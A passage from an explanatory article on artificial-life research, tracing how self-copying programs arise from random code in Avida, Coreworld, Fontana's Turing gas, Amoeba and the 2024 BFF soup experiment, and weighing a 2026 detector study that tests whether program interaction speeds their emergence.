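Both heads start at the beginning of the program, so the first round of copying copies each instruction onto itself and leaves both heads at the end. The program then tries to divide, but there is no copy yet, so the instruction fails and Avida ignores it. The last two letters send the read head back to the beginning and leave the write head where the blank memory starts. The processor passes through the blank memory, returns to the beginning and runs the loop again. This time it fills the blank memory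 with a copy, and the division succeeds. The second `v` lets the program copy two instructions per pass, but the method doesn't seem to require it.

### Two families with different futures

The 914 replicators fall into 41 clusters. Within a cluster, changing one instruction at a time can turn any program into any other, and every program along the way also replicates. Twenty clusters contain only one program, and the four largest contain nearly three-quarters of the replicators.

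Each cluster belongs entirely to one of two families, which C G and colleagues named after pairs of letters common in their code. The program above belongs to the *fg* family. Programs in the *hc* family separate their heads directly. `h-alloc` leaves the program's length in a register, and the program moves that number into another register and uses it to jump the write head forward by exactly one program length. LaBar, Hintze and Adami (2015), in *Evolvability Tradeoffs in Emergent Digital Replicators*, had worked out both methods by tracing 15-instruction replicators one step at a time. They found that most *hc* programs had no copying loop, so the processor went round the entire memory to reach the same `h-copy` again, which is slow. Among the eight-instruction replicators, the fastest belonged to the *fg* family and many of the slowest to the *hc* family.

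C G and colleagues then evolved ten populations from each of the 914 replicators for 20,000 updates, with rewards for the nine logic operations and with mutations that could lengthen or shorten a program. Almost all the replicators became fitter, but the fg programs improved more and grew longer. According to the paper's results, only fg programs evolved any logic operations, but according to its discussion, hc programs failed to do so "in most populations". The way the first replicator copied itself therefore strongly affected what its descendants could evolve. Single mutations could not turn one family into the other while programs stayed at eight instructions, though C G and colleagues thought that longer programs might make this possible.

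A final experiment put the replicators in direct competition. Each of its 200 runs began with ten copies of each of the 914 in one world with room for 10,000 programs and lasted 50,000 updates. The winner was the original ancestor of the most common program at the end. With equal chances, each replicator would have won about 0.2 runs on average, but three of them won 37, 49 and 45 runs, or about 65% of the total. These three were the fittest of the 914 at the start. They use the same eight instructions and differ only in the order of the first three, and one of them is `wvvfgxgb`. Most of the other winners came from the same clusters.

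C G and colleagues concluded that chance matters less if replicators arise often. When many are present, the fastest usually takes over and its descendants make up the population. When they arise rarely, the first to appear has no rivals, and later evolution depends on which kind it is. The experiment supports the claim about frequent replicators only when they start at the same moment in equal numbers. A replicator that arose later would compete with a population that had already evolved, and might lose even if it was fast.

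The fastest replicators here were also the ones that later evolved new abilities. When LaBar and colleagues held programs at 15 instructions, however, the family that improved more at copying evolved fewer new abilities. C G and colleagues attribute the difference to length, because programs in their own experiment could grow, and the extra instructions left room for new code to evolve.

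## Early experiments without a hand-written ancestor in Coreworld and Amoeba

The Avida census counted replicators among random programs that each ran alone. Nearly three decades earlier, researchers had begun putting random code into a shared memory to see what formed. Programs in that memory could change or run one another's code.

### Coreworld

Steen Rasmussen and three colleagues at the Technical University of Denmark built a simulator that used the machine language of Core War but left out the contest between programs. They called it VENUS in *Core-Evolution* (Rasmussen, Feldberg and colleagues, 1989), but it later became known as Coreworld. Its memory is a ring of 3,584 cells, each holding one of ten instructions. Up to 220 pointers move through the ring, and each marks an instruction for the simulator to run at the next update. `MOV` copies the contents of one cell into another, `SPL`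 splits one pointer into two, and `DAT` removes any pointer that reaches it. An instruction can affect only cells within a fixed distance, called its reach, which the experimenters set.

Running an instruction used energy. Each cell stored less than one instruction needed, so a pointer could run an instruction only if the cells around it together held enough. The stores refilled by a fixed amount at each update, up to a maximum. Rasmussen and colleagues called a memory that refilled slowly a desert and one that refilled quickly a jungle, where many pointers could stay active close together. They also added noise by having `MOV` sometimes write a random instruction instead of the one it was copying, and by occasionally placing a new pointer at a random cell.

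Some runs began with random code and one pointer on a harmless instruction. In deserts, these runs settled into simple loops. In jungles, they also produced clusters of `SPL` instructions that supplied each other with pointers, but many pointers got stuck. In one jungle run, 212 of the 220 pointers ended up on instructions that sent them straight back to the same cell, and the memory was still in this state after 435,000 updates. Rasmussen and colleagues found traces of a one-instruction copier, a `MOV` that writes itself into the next cell and then runs there. They did not report any larger copier taking over from a purely random start.

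The more dramatic results came from runs that the researchers seeded with MICE, an eight-instruction program that had won a Core War tournament. MICE copies itself with a loop, much like Ray's ancestor, and then uses `SPL` to start the copy running. It spread at first and then died out. Every `MOV` could introduce an error, and changing any one of MICE's instructions stops it from replicating. If 5% of copied instructions changed at random, for example, about a third of the copies would contain at least one error. A stray pointer that enters MICE's code also stops it from replicating, and other programs could overwrite the good copies.

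Some of the broken copies still had a working copy loop but no longer copied the whole program. They wrote a single instruction into one cell after another until they too broke down, which left long stretches of identical code. What happened next depended largely on which instructions the loops had multiplied:

| Start | Reach of instructions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| MICE | 100 cells | In one run, two large regions of `MOV` and `SPL`, with over 800 copies of each instruction |
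| MICE | Whole memory | Almost every cell held `MOV` or `SPL` |
| MICE | Whole memory | Over 2,800 cells held a comparison instruction, with small programs jumping about |
| MICE | Whole memory | 1,323 cells held an addition instruction, and only 78 pointers were still active |

The mixture of `MOV` and `SPL` lasts because `MOV` copies both instructions and `SPL` creates more pointers to execute them. Most cells near a `MOV` contain one of the two, so that is usually what it copies. Each new pointer usually lands on a `MOV` or another `SPL`, so the region doesn't run out of pointers. A copying error does little damage because the cells around it do the same job. The region expands as its `MOV` instructions write beyond its edge.

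This replication is looser than that of Ray's programs, because the mixture keeps roughly the same ingredients as it spreads but never reproduces a particular sequence. Rasmussen and colleagues compared it to a self-sustaining network of chemical reactions and noted that it has no clear division between genes and body. Because it doesn't depend on an exact order, it is both simple and robust to errors.

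In the 1989 report, the extinction of the planted replicator (MICE) and the success of the `MOV`–`SPL` copiers are stages of the same runs, though Agüera y Arcas and colleagues present them as separate findings. MICE filled the memory with copying loops, which made some instructions far more common than others, and a new structure grew from this altered mixture after MICE had gone. Coreworld therefore shows that a robust copier can form without anyone designing it, but the clearest cases did not begin from random code alone. Rasmussen and colleagues believed that an uneven mixture of random instructions would have worked as well as MICE, but they didn't report a test of this.

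Evolution then stopped, which Rasmussen and colleagues attributed to the small instruction set and the brittleness of complicated programs. Once the memory had settled on a stable mixture, adding another instruction would destroy it.

### The Turing gas

In 1990 Walter Fontana, a theorist at Los Alamos, studied random programs in a system where copying was much easier. His programs were mathematical functions that took functions as input and produced functions as output. He wrote them in a stripped-down version of the programming language LISP, based on the lambda calculus, a notation for computing by substituting one expression into another. In *Functional Self-organization in Complex Systems* (Fontana, 1990), he called a population of these functions a Turing gas because they collide at random like molecules.

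At each step, the simulator picks two functions, f and g, applies f to g, and adds the result to the population. It then deletes one function at random to keep the number constant. Before the deletion, the step is:

```
f + g  →  f + g + f(g)
```

The identity function, i, returns its input unchanged. When the simulator applies it to g, the result is another g, and when it applies one identity to another, the result is a third identity:

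```
i + i  →  3i
```

According to Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, the whole gas often converged to the identity function. This function copies whatever it meets, so it has no copying advantage over other functions. But random deletion removes functions that no collision replaces, and once only identities remain, the gas can't produce anything else.

Fontana and Buss (1994), in *The Arrival of the Fittest*, found that a gas of random functions typically ended as a small set in which every function was copied by some member of the set. Often only one function remained, which copied itself. The identity function was the simplest of several that could do this. In other runs, a few functions copied each other in a circle, but most of these groups collapsed to a single replicator when Fontana and Buss added a few random functions.

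The identity copies itself only in a weak sense. It contains no code for finding its own ends, reading itself or writing a copy. The collision rule keeps both inputs and adds the output, so by Langton's standard the rule does most of the copying. How quickly replicators appear in a substrate therefore means little unless we know how much of the copying the substrate does.

To see anything else, the experimenters had to forbid copying. Fontana pointed out that the simulator could simply ignore any collision whose product matched one of the two functions that produced it, without any change to the language. When Fontana and Buss applied this rule, the gas developed what they called *organizations*, groups that persist because their members keep producing each other. The simplest one contained functions that each take a series of inputs and return one of them. Let A(i, j) be the function that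 takes i inputs and returns the j-th. Two laws describe every collision in the group:

```
A(i, j) applied to A(k, l)  =  A(i−1, j−1)        if j > 1
A(i, 1) applied to A(k, l)  =  A(k+i−1, l+i−1)    if i > 1
```

The first law produces functions with smaller numbers and the second produces functions with larger ones, so the group can replace members lost to random deletion. In *What would be conserved if "the tape were played twice"?* (1994), Fontana and Buss argued that their model generally produces self-reproducing functions when copying is allowed and self-maintaining organizations when it is not.

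### Amoeba

Andrew Pargellis, at Bell Laboratories in New Jersey, built Amoeba to find out what makes a replicator likely to arise from random code. Unlike the Coreworld runs with MICE, his experiments contained no hand-written copier at any stage. He published the first results in *The spontaneous generation of digital "Life"* (1996). *Digital Organisms Emerge From Random Code Soup* (Braunberg 1996), an article in *SIGNAL* magazine, describes the set-up and is the source of the figures below unless another is named.

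Amoeba's programs were up to 30 instructions long and used a language with 16 instructions. Three of these carried out most of the steps of reproduction. One obtained memory for a child, one copied a single instruction into it, and one set the child's registers so that it could run. The copy instruction used a register that started at 1 and rose by one after each copy, so repeating it copied successive instructions of the program. Another register initially held the program's length, so programs didn't need the measuring code that took up more than a quarter of Ray's ancestor. The shortest self-sufficient replicator had five instructions.

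Pargellis started each run with 40 random programs, with lengths spread evenly from 1 to 25 instructions. If none could reproduce, the simulator added another 40 after a set time. About one random program in 10,000 could replicate, so the first replicator would take an average of 250 batches to appear. When the memory's 1,000 slots were full, a reaper routine killed about a third of the programs, starting with older ones. The simulator refilled about 50 of the empty slots with random programs and left the rest for offspring. Pargellis completed more than 100 experiments.

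*Modelling of abiogenesis* (Tyler, 1996) quotes a *New Scientist* report that describes a different start, with random code in 700 of the 1,000 slots. The two accounts may describe different versions. If the figure of one in 10,000 applied to both, the first 700 programs would include a replicator in only about 7% of runs, and most runs would still depend on random code supplied later.

Replicators were about 1,700 times as common in Amoeba as in LaBar and colleagues' sample of 15-instruction Avida programs. Pargellis designed Amoeba so that replicators would arise often enough to study. He kept the instruction set small, limited the length of programs, and gave every register a useful starting value. Amoeba's rate of one in 10,000 therefore shows how common replicators can be in a favourable language, and is not an estimate for ordinary ones.

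The replicators evolved in two stages. They first lost instructions that did nothing, which quickly shortened them. They then gained more copy instructions, and a program with four could copy itself four times as fast as a program with one. Some of the new copy instructions arose in code that a program jumped over, where mutations could accumulate without harm. If a later mutation removed the jump, the program copied itself faster. About 10% of offspring had a mutation, and 97% of mutations left a program unable to replicate successfully. As the evolved programs became more efficient, newly generated random programs were less likely to get established.

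Parasites, which Braunberg called viruses, followed. Most had only two or three instructions, and as runs matured, clouds of them often surrounded the colonies of replicators. Some programs also captured a neighbour's pointer, which gave them some of the neighbour's processor time. Braunberg doesn't say whether the parasites descended from replicators, as Ray's did. Many could have come directly from the supply of random code. With 16 possible instructions, a particular sequence of two arises on average once in 256 tries and a sequence of three once in 4,096, so such short code would appear far more often than a complete replicator.

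Later versions made the language less favourable to self-replication. *Digital Life Behavior in the Amoeba World* describes a set of 32 instructions that can carry out any computation. Random sequences of these instructions still gave rise to self-replicating programs. Programs in Amoeba have no write protection, so they can overwrite each other, unlike programs in Tierra.

### Whether interaction between programs helps

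Pargellis's experiments showed that a replicator can arise by chance from random code without needing any interaction between programs, at least in a small language whose instructions suit copying. If one random program in 10,000 replicates, generating enough random programs will produce a replicator, as the Avida searches later confirmed. Adami and LaBar (2015), in *From Entropy to Information*, estimated from those searches that only about five of the 15 instructions in a typical Avida replicator had to be right.

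The 32-instruction version of Amoeba gives the best early evidence that interaction between programs can help replicators arise. *Spontaneous Generation and Colony Formation in the Amoeba World* (2000) describes a language designed so that a random program would need nine essential instructions to replicate. But colonies arose whose members replicated with only seven, by sharing pointers with their neighbours. If each essential instruction must be one particular choice out of 32, a program that needs seven is 1,024 times as likely to arise as one that needs nine. The real advantage would be smaller, since a program with only seven also needs suitable neighbours.

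Interaction might also help by changing which instructions are common before any replicator exists. Greenbaum and Pargellis (2017), in *Self-Replicators Emerge from a Self-Organizing Prebiotic Computer World*, tested a version of Amoeba with changes that researchers had expected to make chance replicators very unlikely. Replicators formed anyway. First, some instructions became more common than others. Then short pieces of code, some of which could combine into replicators, spread through the memory.

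Adami and LaBar showed why an uneven mixture can matter. They generated a billion random strings of seven letters and found no instance of the word "origins". When they drew letters with the frequencies of ordinary English, another billion strings contained the word twice. Similarly, if a replicator needs nine particular instructions and each becomes twice as common, a random sequence is 512 times as likely to contain them all in the right places.

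But the mixture can also become less favorable to replicators. Coreworld's copying loops sometimes filled the memory with `MOV` and `SPL`, which could sustain each other, and sometimes with additions, after which most activity stopped. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues later claimed that self-modification was the main source of replicators in most of their systems. The early experiments can't show whether interaction speeds up emergence on balance. To find out, an experimenter would have to run the same language twice, once with every program isolated and once in a shared memory, and compare how many instructions the computer executes before the first replicator appears.

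## Self-copying programs from random bytes in the 2024 Google experiment

The Coreworld and Amoeba experiments left open whether programs that can rewrite one another produce a replicator sooner than programs that each run alone. In 2024, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues reported that self-copying programs took over a soup of random bytes in many of their runs. They argued that most of these replicators came from self-modification rather than from chance arrangements in the initial bytes or random mutation, which seemed to answer the question. In July 2026, two members of that team and three other researchers tested the argument with a tool that detects individual replicators and found only partial support for it.

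### The soup and its language

The 2024 soup holds 2<sup>17</sup>, or 131,072, programs, each a tape of 64 bytes. At the start every byte is random, with all 256 values equally likely. In each epoch the simulator draws random ordered pairs of tapes, joins each pair into one tape of 128 bytes, runs that as a single program, and cuts it in half again. For tapes A and B:

```
A + B  →  split(run(AB))  =  A′ + B′
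```

The simulator never adds or removes a tape. A tape changes only when running code writes to it or when a mutation randomizes one of its bytes, and the default mutation rate is 0.024%. If every tape has a partner, each epoch has 65,536 runs, so an experiment of 16,000 epochs has about a billion runs.

The language is an extension of Brainfuck, which Urban Müller designed with only eight instructions. Brainfuck normally keeps a program apart from its data, so a program can't read or change its own code. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues put both on the same tape. They also replaced the instructions for input and output with instructions that copy a byte from one place on the tape to another. They call the result BFF. It has two movable pointers, head0 and head1, and ten instructions:

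```
<  >    move head0 one byte left or right
{  }    move head1 one byte left or right
-  +    subtract 1 from, or add 1 to, the byte at head0
.       copy the byte at head0 to head1
,       copy the byte at head1 to head0
[       if the byte at head0 is zero, jump forward to the matching ]
]       if the byte at head0 is not zero, jump back to the matching [
```

Execution and both heads start at the first byte of the left-hand tape. The other 246 byte values do nothing when executed, though a program can still copy them. A run ends after 8,192 steps, or earlier if execution reaches the end of the program or has to jump to a matching bracket that doesn't exist. A random 64-byte tape contains 2.5 instructions on average (64 × 10/256), so most runs in a fresh soup change little or nothing.

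### How one of the copiers works

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues took a replicator from one of their runs, moved its instructions together and replaced every other byte with a space, which left its behaviour unchanged:

```
position   0 1 2 3 4 5 6 7    8 to 55    56 57 58 59 60 61 62 63
byte       [ [ { . > ] - ]    spaces      ]  -  ]  >  .  {  [  [
```

They joined it to a tape of zeros, at positions 64 to 127, and ran the pair. It starts like this:

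| Step | Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | `[` `[` | The byte at head0 is not zero, so the program enters both loops |
| 3 | `{` | head1 moves left from position 0 and wraps round to 127, the end of the neighbour |
| 4 | `.` | Byte 0 goes to position 127 |
| 5 | `>` | head0 moves to position 1 |
| 6 | `]` | Byte 1 is not zero, so the program jumps back |
| 7 | `{` | head1 moves to 126 |
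| 8 | `.` | Byte 1 goes to position 126 |

Each pass through the loop takes four steps and copies one byte. At step 256 the loop copies the last byte from position 63 to position 64, and the neighbour is now a complete copy. Each head then crosses into the program the other has just covered, and the loop copies the new program back over the original until the step limit. This changes nothing because the bytes already match.

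Head0 moves right while head1 moves left, so the copy comes out backwards. This is why the tape is a palindrome. The eight instructions on the left do the copying, and the eight on the right are their mirror image, so the backwards copy begins with the same loop as the original. Without the mirror image, the copy's instructions would be in reverse order at the far end of the tape, beginning with an unmatched `]` that halts the program.

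The outer pair of brackets lets the program continue copying after it reaches a zero byte. The inner loop ends whenever head0 reaches a zero, which would otherwise leave the copy unfinished. The program then runs `-`, which subtracts 1 and wraps the zero round to 255, the largest value a byte can hold. The outer `]` sends the program back into the inner loop, and copying resumes with a harmless 255 in place of the zero.

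All this assumes that the copier is on the left. If it is on the right, next to a tape with no working instructions, the program runs through the left-hand tape without effect and reaches the copier with both heads still at position 0. The copier then runs as before, but copies the left-hand tape onto itself. It replaces 59 of its own bytes, starting from the last position, until it overwrites the bracket that closes its inner loop. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues don't describe this case, but it follows from the rules, and it affects how often a lone copier survives.

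The copier does less than a von Neumann self-replicating machine. Cotler and colleagues note that program-based replicators only copy a description, while the host system does the construction.

### Detecting a takeover

A replicator may copy only part of its tape, or copy it to an unexpected position, which makes it hard to recognize. The whole-soup statistic that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues used instead is called *high-order entropy*. For a string x of n bytes it is

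```
high-order entropy  =  H(x) − K(x)/n
```

Here H(x) is the Shannon entropy of the individual bytes, which measures how evenly the soup uses the 256 possible values. Its maximum is 8 bits per byte. K(x) is the Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints x. No procedure can compute K exactly, so the researchers estimated it from the soup's size after compression with brotli, an ordinary file compressor.

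The subtraction isolates the order that comes from how bytes combine. Random bytes have an entropy of 8 bits and don't compress, so they score about zero. A soup of only zeros compresses to almost nothing, but its entropy is also zero, so it scores zero too. If every tape is a copy of one tape that contains 64 different byte values once each, the entropy is log<sub>2</sub> 64, or 6 bits, but the soup still compresses to almost nothing, so the score is close to 6. When the researchers compared mutation rates, they counted a run as having changed state once its soup reached a score of 1.

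Across 1,000 runs, the score rose during the first 1,000 epochs and then, on average, fell again before any replicator took over. The researchers called this pattern strange. Programs were evidently changing the soup long before then.

To find out where a replicator came from, the researchers adapted the radioactive tracers that biologists use to follow a substance through the body. They attached a *tracer token* to every byte, recording the epoch in which the byte entered the soup, its position and its original value. When a program copies a byte, it also copies the token, which replaces the one at the destination. The `+` and `-` instructions change a byte's value but not its token. The soup starts with 2<sup>23</sup> tokens (about 8.4 million), all different.

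In a soup without a takeover, the number of different tokens slowly falls to about 3 million and stays there, because mutation adds new tokens about as fast as accidental copying wipes out old ones. In a takeover, the number drops suddenly and a few tokens fill the soup. In the run the researchers traced, this drop coincided with the jump in high-order entropy.

In that run, the tokens led back to a single pair of tapes in epoch 2,354, where copying from one tape to another produced the first replicator. This replicator could not tolerate zeros, and a new family of replicators took over the soup only after a period that the researchers call "zero-poisoning". Under the loop rule, a plain copying loop halts at the first zero it meets and leaves the rest of the tape uncopied, which may explain the problem. The palindromic copier's outer loop is one remedy. The tape that first held a replicator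 also kept changing, and some bytes from its epoch 2,355 version appeared in its later states.

### Results over 1,000 runs

The researchers carried out four kinds of experiment, with 1,000 runs of each:

| Starting soup | Randomness added later | Epochs | Runs with a takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random bytes | Mutation and random pairing | 16,000 | About 40% |
| Random bytes | None: no mutation, fixed sequence of pairings | 16,000 | About 50% |
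| Random bytes | Mutation and random pairing | 128 | 3 of 1,000 |
| Random bytes plus one palindromic copier | Mutation and random pairing | 128 | 22% |

The 128-epoch runs test whether the replicators were there from the beginning. Replicators took over in only 3 of 1,000 random soups, compared with 22% of soups that had one planted. If a replicator present by luck would do as well as the planted one, at most about 1.4% of random soups (0.3% divided by 22%) contained one at the start, which is far too few to explain takeovers in 40% of the long runs. A chance replicator may well be worse at spreading than the planted palindromic one, but it would have to be about thirty times worse to explain the difference.

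Mutation was not needed to produce replicators, since they also arose in runs without it. In a separate comparison of mutation rates, takeover was about as common with no mutation as at the default rate, and it happened sooner at higher rates. The researchers then removed the randomness in the pairings as well, so that the starting bytes determined everything that followed. Takeovers became slightly more common, which surprised them. Any replicator that wasn't in the starting soup of such a run must have come from programs writing on tapes.

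The 22% success rate of the planted copier has a simple explanation in the rules. Early on, nearly every partner is a random tape. Half the time the copier is on the left and doubles. Half the time it is on the right, and then it destroys itself by copying its neighbour, unless the left-hand tape stops the program before it gets that far. A stray `]` in the left-hand tape will usually do this, either by halting the run or by trapping it in a loop. A tape of 64 random bytes has no `]` with probability (255/256)<sup>64</sup>, or about 0.78. Call this d, and let x be the chance that the descendants of one copier eventually die out. Then

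```
x = ½·x² + ½·d + ½·(1 − d)·x
```

The terms stand for doubling, destruction and survival without a copy. The equation has two solutions, x = 1 and x = d. The smaller applies, so the copier's line survives with probability 1 − 0.78 = 0.22. This matches the measured figure, although the calculation ignores mutation and the few random tapes that damage a copier in other ways. Takeover is slow at first because the expected number of copies grows by only about 11% per epoch, so reaching most of a soup of this size takes on the order of a hundred epochs.

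In one version of the experiment, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues put 32,400 tapes on a 240 by 135 grid and let each interact only with tapes up to two places away in either direction. Replicators still emerged, but they spread across the grid as a wave. On a square grid of n tapes, the time they take to take over grows like √n, compared with log n when any two tapes can interact. The slower spread gave different kinds of replicator time to coexist and compete.

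They also tried putting all the code on one long tape, usually of 65,536 bytes, instead of on separate tapes. The simulator started execution at random places on this tape. The kind of replicator that arose depended on where the heads began. When both heads started at the same place as execution, trivial replicators without a loop quickly filled the tape. Replicators with loops appeared only when head1 started some distance away, apparently more than 8 bytes.

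### Imperfect replicators and the missing parasites

Agüera y Arcas has since described other runs in more detail, using a smaller version of BFF with seven instructions, in which the first two bytes of the tape set the starting positions of the heads. His article for Nautilus describes a run in which the bytes mostly kept their original values at first. After about 2 million interactions, imperfect replicators were overwriting each other in short-lived combinations, and at about 5.6 million there emerged a replicator that copied whole tapes. Antikythera's *Origins*, a chapter from his book, explains the intermediate stage. Single instructions sometimes write other instructions, so code slowly becomes more common, and short pieces of code begin to copy fragments of tape into arbitrary places. When pieces that copy well land next to each other, they can combine into code that copies better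 than either.

Agüera y Arcas called these combinations symbiotic and argued that they matter more than mutation as a source of novelty. He pointed out that programs kept gaining code after self-copying programs took over, when tapes already copied themselves in full. A handful of instructions would have been enough to copy a tape, but instructions often filled most of the 64 bytes, in nested loops that ran for thousands of steps. By then the soup could be compressed to about 5% of its original size.

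None of these accounts reports a parasite like Tierra's, and Agüera y Arcas and colleagues use the word only when describing Tierra. The closest match is in Antikythera, which describes *sub-replicators*, pieces of code that copy themselves within a tape that is already a replicator. Unlike Tierra's parasites, sub-replicators have their own copying code. A sub-replicator can damage its host's copying code, which usually destroys the sub-replicator too because it can no longer reach new tapes. Others do no harm, and some make extra copies of the host's code that protect it against mutation. Agüera y Arcas saw an overall tendency toward helpful sub-replicators.

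The rules of BFF do permit a cruder parasitism. When a copier on the right copies an inert tape over itself, the inert tape multiplies using another program's machinery. The new copy is backwards and begins with five of the copier's bytes, but an inert tape is usually still inert when reversed, so it could be copied again the same way. Unlike in Tierra, the host is destroyed, and no mutant has to evolve the ability to exploit a copier, since almost any inert tape will do. The experimenters did not measure whether lines of such tapes persisted for long or whether later replicators evolved ways to avoid copying them. Their analysis tracked how ordered the soup was, not which programs copied which, so the absence of parasites from the 2024 results means only that nobody reported them.

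### A detector for single replicators

High-order entropy detects replicators only when they take over, so the 2024 runs could not show how often replicators emerged. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) removed this limitation in *BFF* with a test that works on any single program.

The test puts the program on the left half of a joined tape, fills the right half with random bytes and runs the pair. It then moves the contents of the right half to the left, fills the right half with fresh random bytes and runs the pair again. It does this five times in a row, and repeats the whole chain on nine separate tapes. To pass, a program must copy itself, and each copy must do the same, for five generations.

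After the last run, the left halves hold the fourth generation and the right halves hold the fifth. Knierim and colleagues count the positions at which at least three of the nine left halves have the same byte as the original program, and the positions at which at least three of the nine right halves agree with one another. The program's score is the lower of the two counts, from 0 to 64, and a program with a score of at least 48 qualifies as a replicator. The test compares the right halves only with each other because some programs reverse their byte order each time they copy themselves. Four reversals restore the original order, so the left halves can still match the original program, but the right halves are backwards.

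Requiring a perfect score would be too strict, since a replicator may not copy bytes it doesn't need. The cut-off of 48 is somewhat arbitrary, but the results barely changed for any cut-off above about 20. This is plausible because middling scores rarely occur by chance. For random bytes, the chance that three or more of nine tapes match the original at a given position is about 5 in a million.

The detector misses programs that copy themselves to a different position on the neighbouring tape, which Knierim and colleagues call semi-replicators. It can also pass a program that will fail later. Their example is a tape that alternates the byte values 128 and 130, with a four-byte copying program near the front. Each copy is shifted by two positions, which leaves 56 of the 64 bytes unchanged, but the copying code eventually wraps round the end of the tape and breaks.

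### Interaction compared with random sampling

Knierim and colleagues used the detector to make almost exactly the comparison that the early experiments lacked. They ran a soup of interacting programs and tested both tapes after every interaction. Then they tested random programs that never interacted and counted how many it took to find one that copied itself. Their main variant of BFF has only one copy instruction, which also moves the read head automatically, and they report very similar results for several other variants.

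In the soup, the first replicator appeared on average after about 2.5 million interactions, which is 5 million programs tested. The random programs differed in how often each byte value appeared:

| How the programs arose | Programs tested before the first replicator | Compared with the soup |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction in a soup | 5 million | – |
| Random, all byte values equally likely | 29 million | 5.8 times as many |
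| Random, byte values as common as those the soup writes shortly before a takeover | 1.7 million | 2.9 times fewer |
| Random, half instructions and half other bytes | 450,000 | 11 times fewer |
| Random, as above, but with the value 64 counted among the instructions | 94,000 | 53 times fewer |

Knierim and colleagues give the last improvement as roughly a factor of 25. This is consistent with dividing 2.5 million interactions by 94,000 programs, but each interaction produces two programs to test, so the factor is 53 when both sides count programs. Their other comparisons use the same unit on both sides.

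The value 64 makes it easier for the two heads to start exactly 64 bytes apart, at the same position on each tape. A program that starts this way can copy itself to the right place without first lining up its heads.

The comparison in the second row most resembles the 2024 experiment. Starting from uniformly random bytes, the interacting soup found replicators in about a sixth as many tests as random sampling. But the third row suggests that much of this advantage came from changing which bytes were common. Adami and LaBar had shown in their word experiment how much an uneven mixture can help. Independent random programs drawn from the soup's own late mixture needed only a third as many tests as the soup, although that comparison somewhat favors sampling, because the soup had to spend time reaching the mixture. Finding the mixture would still count in the soup's favor if it were unusually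 good, but simply making half the bytes instructions worked better.

Whoever enriched the mixtures knew which of the 256 byte values were instructions, information that was not built into the soup. Knierim and colleagues compare the enriched mixtures to a soup that already contains the precursors of life. Whether the comparison favours interaction or sampling therefore depends on whether the enrichment can be assumed from the start or must itself be explained.

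Replacing all 64 bytes at once also changes far more than an interaction, which in the main variant altered about 1% of the bytes at first and about 2% shortly before a takeover. Knierim and colleagues therefore also started with a random soup and gave each byte a small chance of being replaced between tests. The table shows how many million programs they tested for each replicator found. The figure for the interacting soup is again 5 million.

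| Chance that a byte changes between tests | All values equally likely | The soup's late mixture | Half instructions | Half instructions or 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 950 | 35 | 7.9 | 1.9 |
| 1 in 100 | 440 | 19 | 4.1 | 0.99 |
| 1 in 50 | 200 | 10 | 2.1 | 0.52 |

The paper concludes that the soup is no better than a simple random process, but these results are more favorable to interaction. With all byte values equally likely, slow mutation needed 40 to 190 times as many tests as the soup. Even with the soup's late mixture, it needed two to seven times as many. Slow mutation beat the soup only with mixtures that the researchers had designed, and at the lowest rate only with the one that included the value 64. Interaction in BFF is a better search method than blind mutation at a similar pace, but mutation with an informed choice of bytes easily beats it.

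The number of programs tested also doesn't measure computing time. Testing one program for replication takes 45 short runs (nine chains of five), while the soup needs no tests. A replicator can spread through a soup without anyone noticing it, but one among isolated random programs has no effect unless a test detects it.

### Blocking combinations of copied code

Agüera y Arcas presented the other test in a 2025 talk as evidence that simpler replicators must fuse, over many generations, before a complex one can arise. According to Stellar Moments' *Blaise Agüera y Arcas* (2026), a summary of the talk, he tracked the ancestry of each new replicator and cancelled any interaction that would have made the family tree too deep, for example deeper than 24 levels. This blocked only about one interaction in a thousand, but replicators did not take over. *Evolution "Doesn't Need" Mutation* (2026),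 a podcast page's description of the same talk, calls this a proof that blocking deep ancestry trees "prevents the transition entirely".

Knierim and colleagues repeated the idea with their detector. They define a *merger* as copying at least two neighbouring bytes that had not been copied together before. Mergers form a tree, since the copied strings may themselves come from earlier mergers. A merger's depth is its level in this tree, and its width is its number of distinct parents. If a merger would exceed a chosen limit, the simulator cancels the interaction and returns both tapes to the soup unchanged.

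Replicators kept emerging. A limit of 2 on depth or width slowed their emergence only somewhat. A limit of 0 forbids copying altogether, so a program can change a tape only by adding 1 to a byte or subtracting 1 from it. About 40% of these runs had still produced a replicator after 50 million epochs. The limits did prevent replicators from taking over. A likely reason is that a new replicator's first full copy of itself is also a merger, so a limit meant to stop replicators from forming instead stops them from multiplying.

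The blocked soups had looked lifeless because the earlier measurement detected only takeovers. The detector shows that replicators arose in such soups but could not spread. Fusion over many generations may still affect which replicators win, or how complicated they become after a takeover, but BFF can produce a replicator without it.

### How much of the 2024 claim survives

The experiment still shows that random bytes, a short list of instructions and a rule for joining tapes are enough to produce programs that copy themselves and fill a soup, without anyone designing them or scoring their fitness. The runs without mutation are also still evidence that such programs can arise from programs writing on tapes, because nothing else changed the soup in those runs.

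The claim that self-modification mainly produces replicators is weaker than it seemed. The researchers compared takeovers in 2024, and takeover requires interaction because isolated programs can't replace each other. If they had tested every program in a soup subject only to mutation, they could have found replicators there too. Knierim and colleagues now conclude that program interaction in BFF "is not an unusually powerful search operator". They still believe that exchanging pieces of genetic code is important in biology, but they don't consider BFF an effective model of it and say that finding a good computational version is an open problem. This undercuts the use of BFF as evidence that symbiosis drives evolution, since Agüera y Arcas also co-wrote the new paper.

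Interaction is more likely to be what makes replicators matter once they exist. *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (2026) describes a soup in which the simulator lets programs interact more often if they can solve polynomial problems, but never copies them. Over a million epochs, programs that could both replicate and solve the problems consistently emerged from random code and spread. Programs that could solve the problems but not replicate were eventually overwritten by programs that could copy themselves. Because the experimenters rewarded a task, the result doesn't show what a soup without rewards would do, but it does show that other abilities can spread along with replication.

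The rates in the 2024 and 2026 papers can't be combined. The 2024 paper's 40% is the share of soups with a takeover, in a ten-instruction language where the heads always start at position 0. The 2026 paper's rate of one replicator in 29 million random programs comes from a variant with different copying instructions and includes replicators that might have died out at once. Multiplying the number of tapes in a 2024 soup by the 2026 rate would not give the chance that the soup starts with a replicator, because changing a single instruction can alter how many bytes a copier needs.

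## Languages that produce replicators and one that has not

Whether random code produces replicators depends heavily on the language. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tried several besides BFF, and the results ranged from a takeover in almost every run to none at all:

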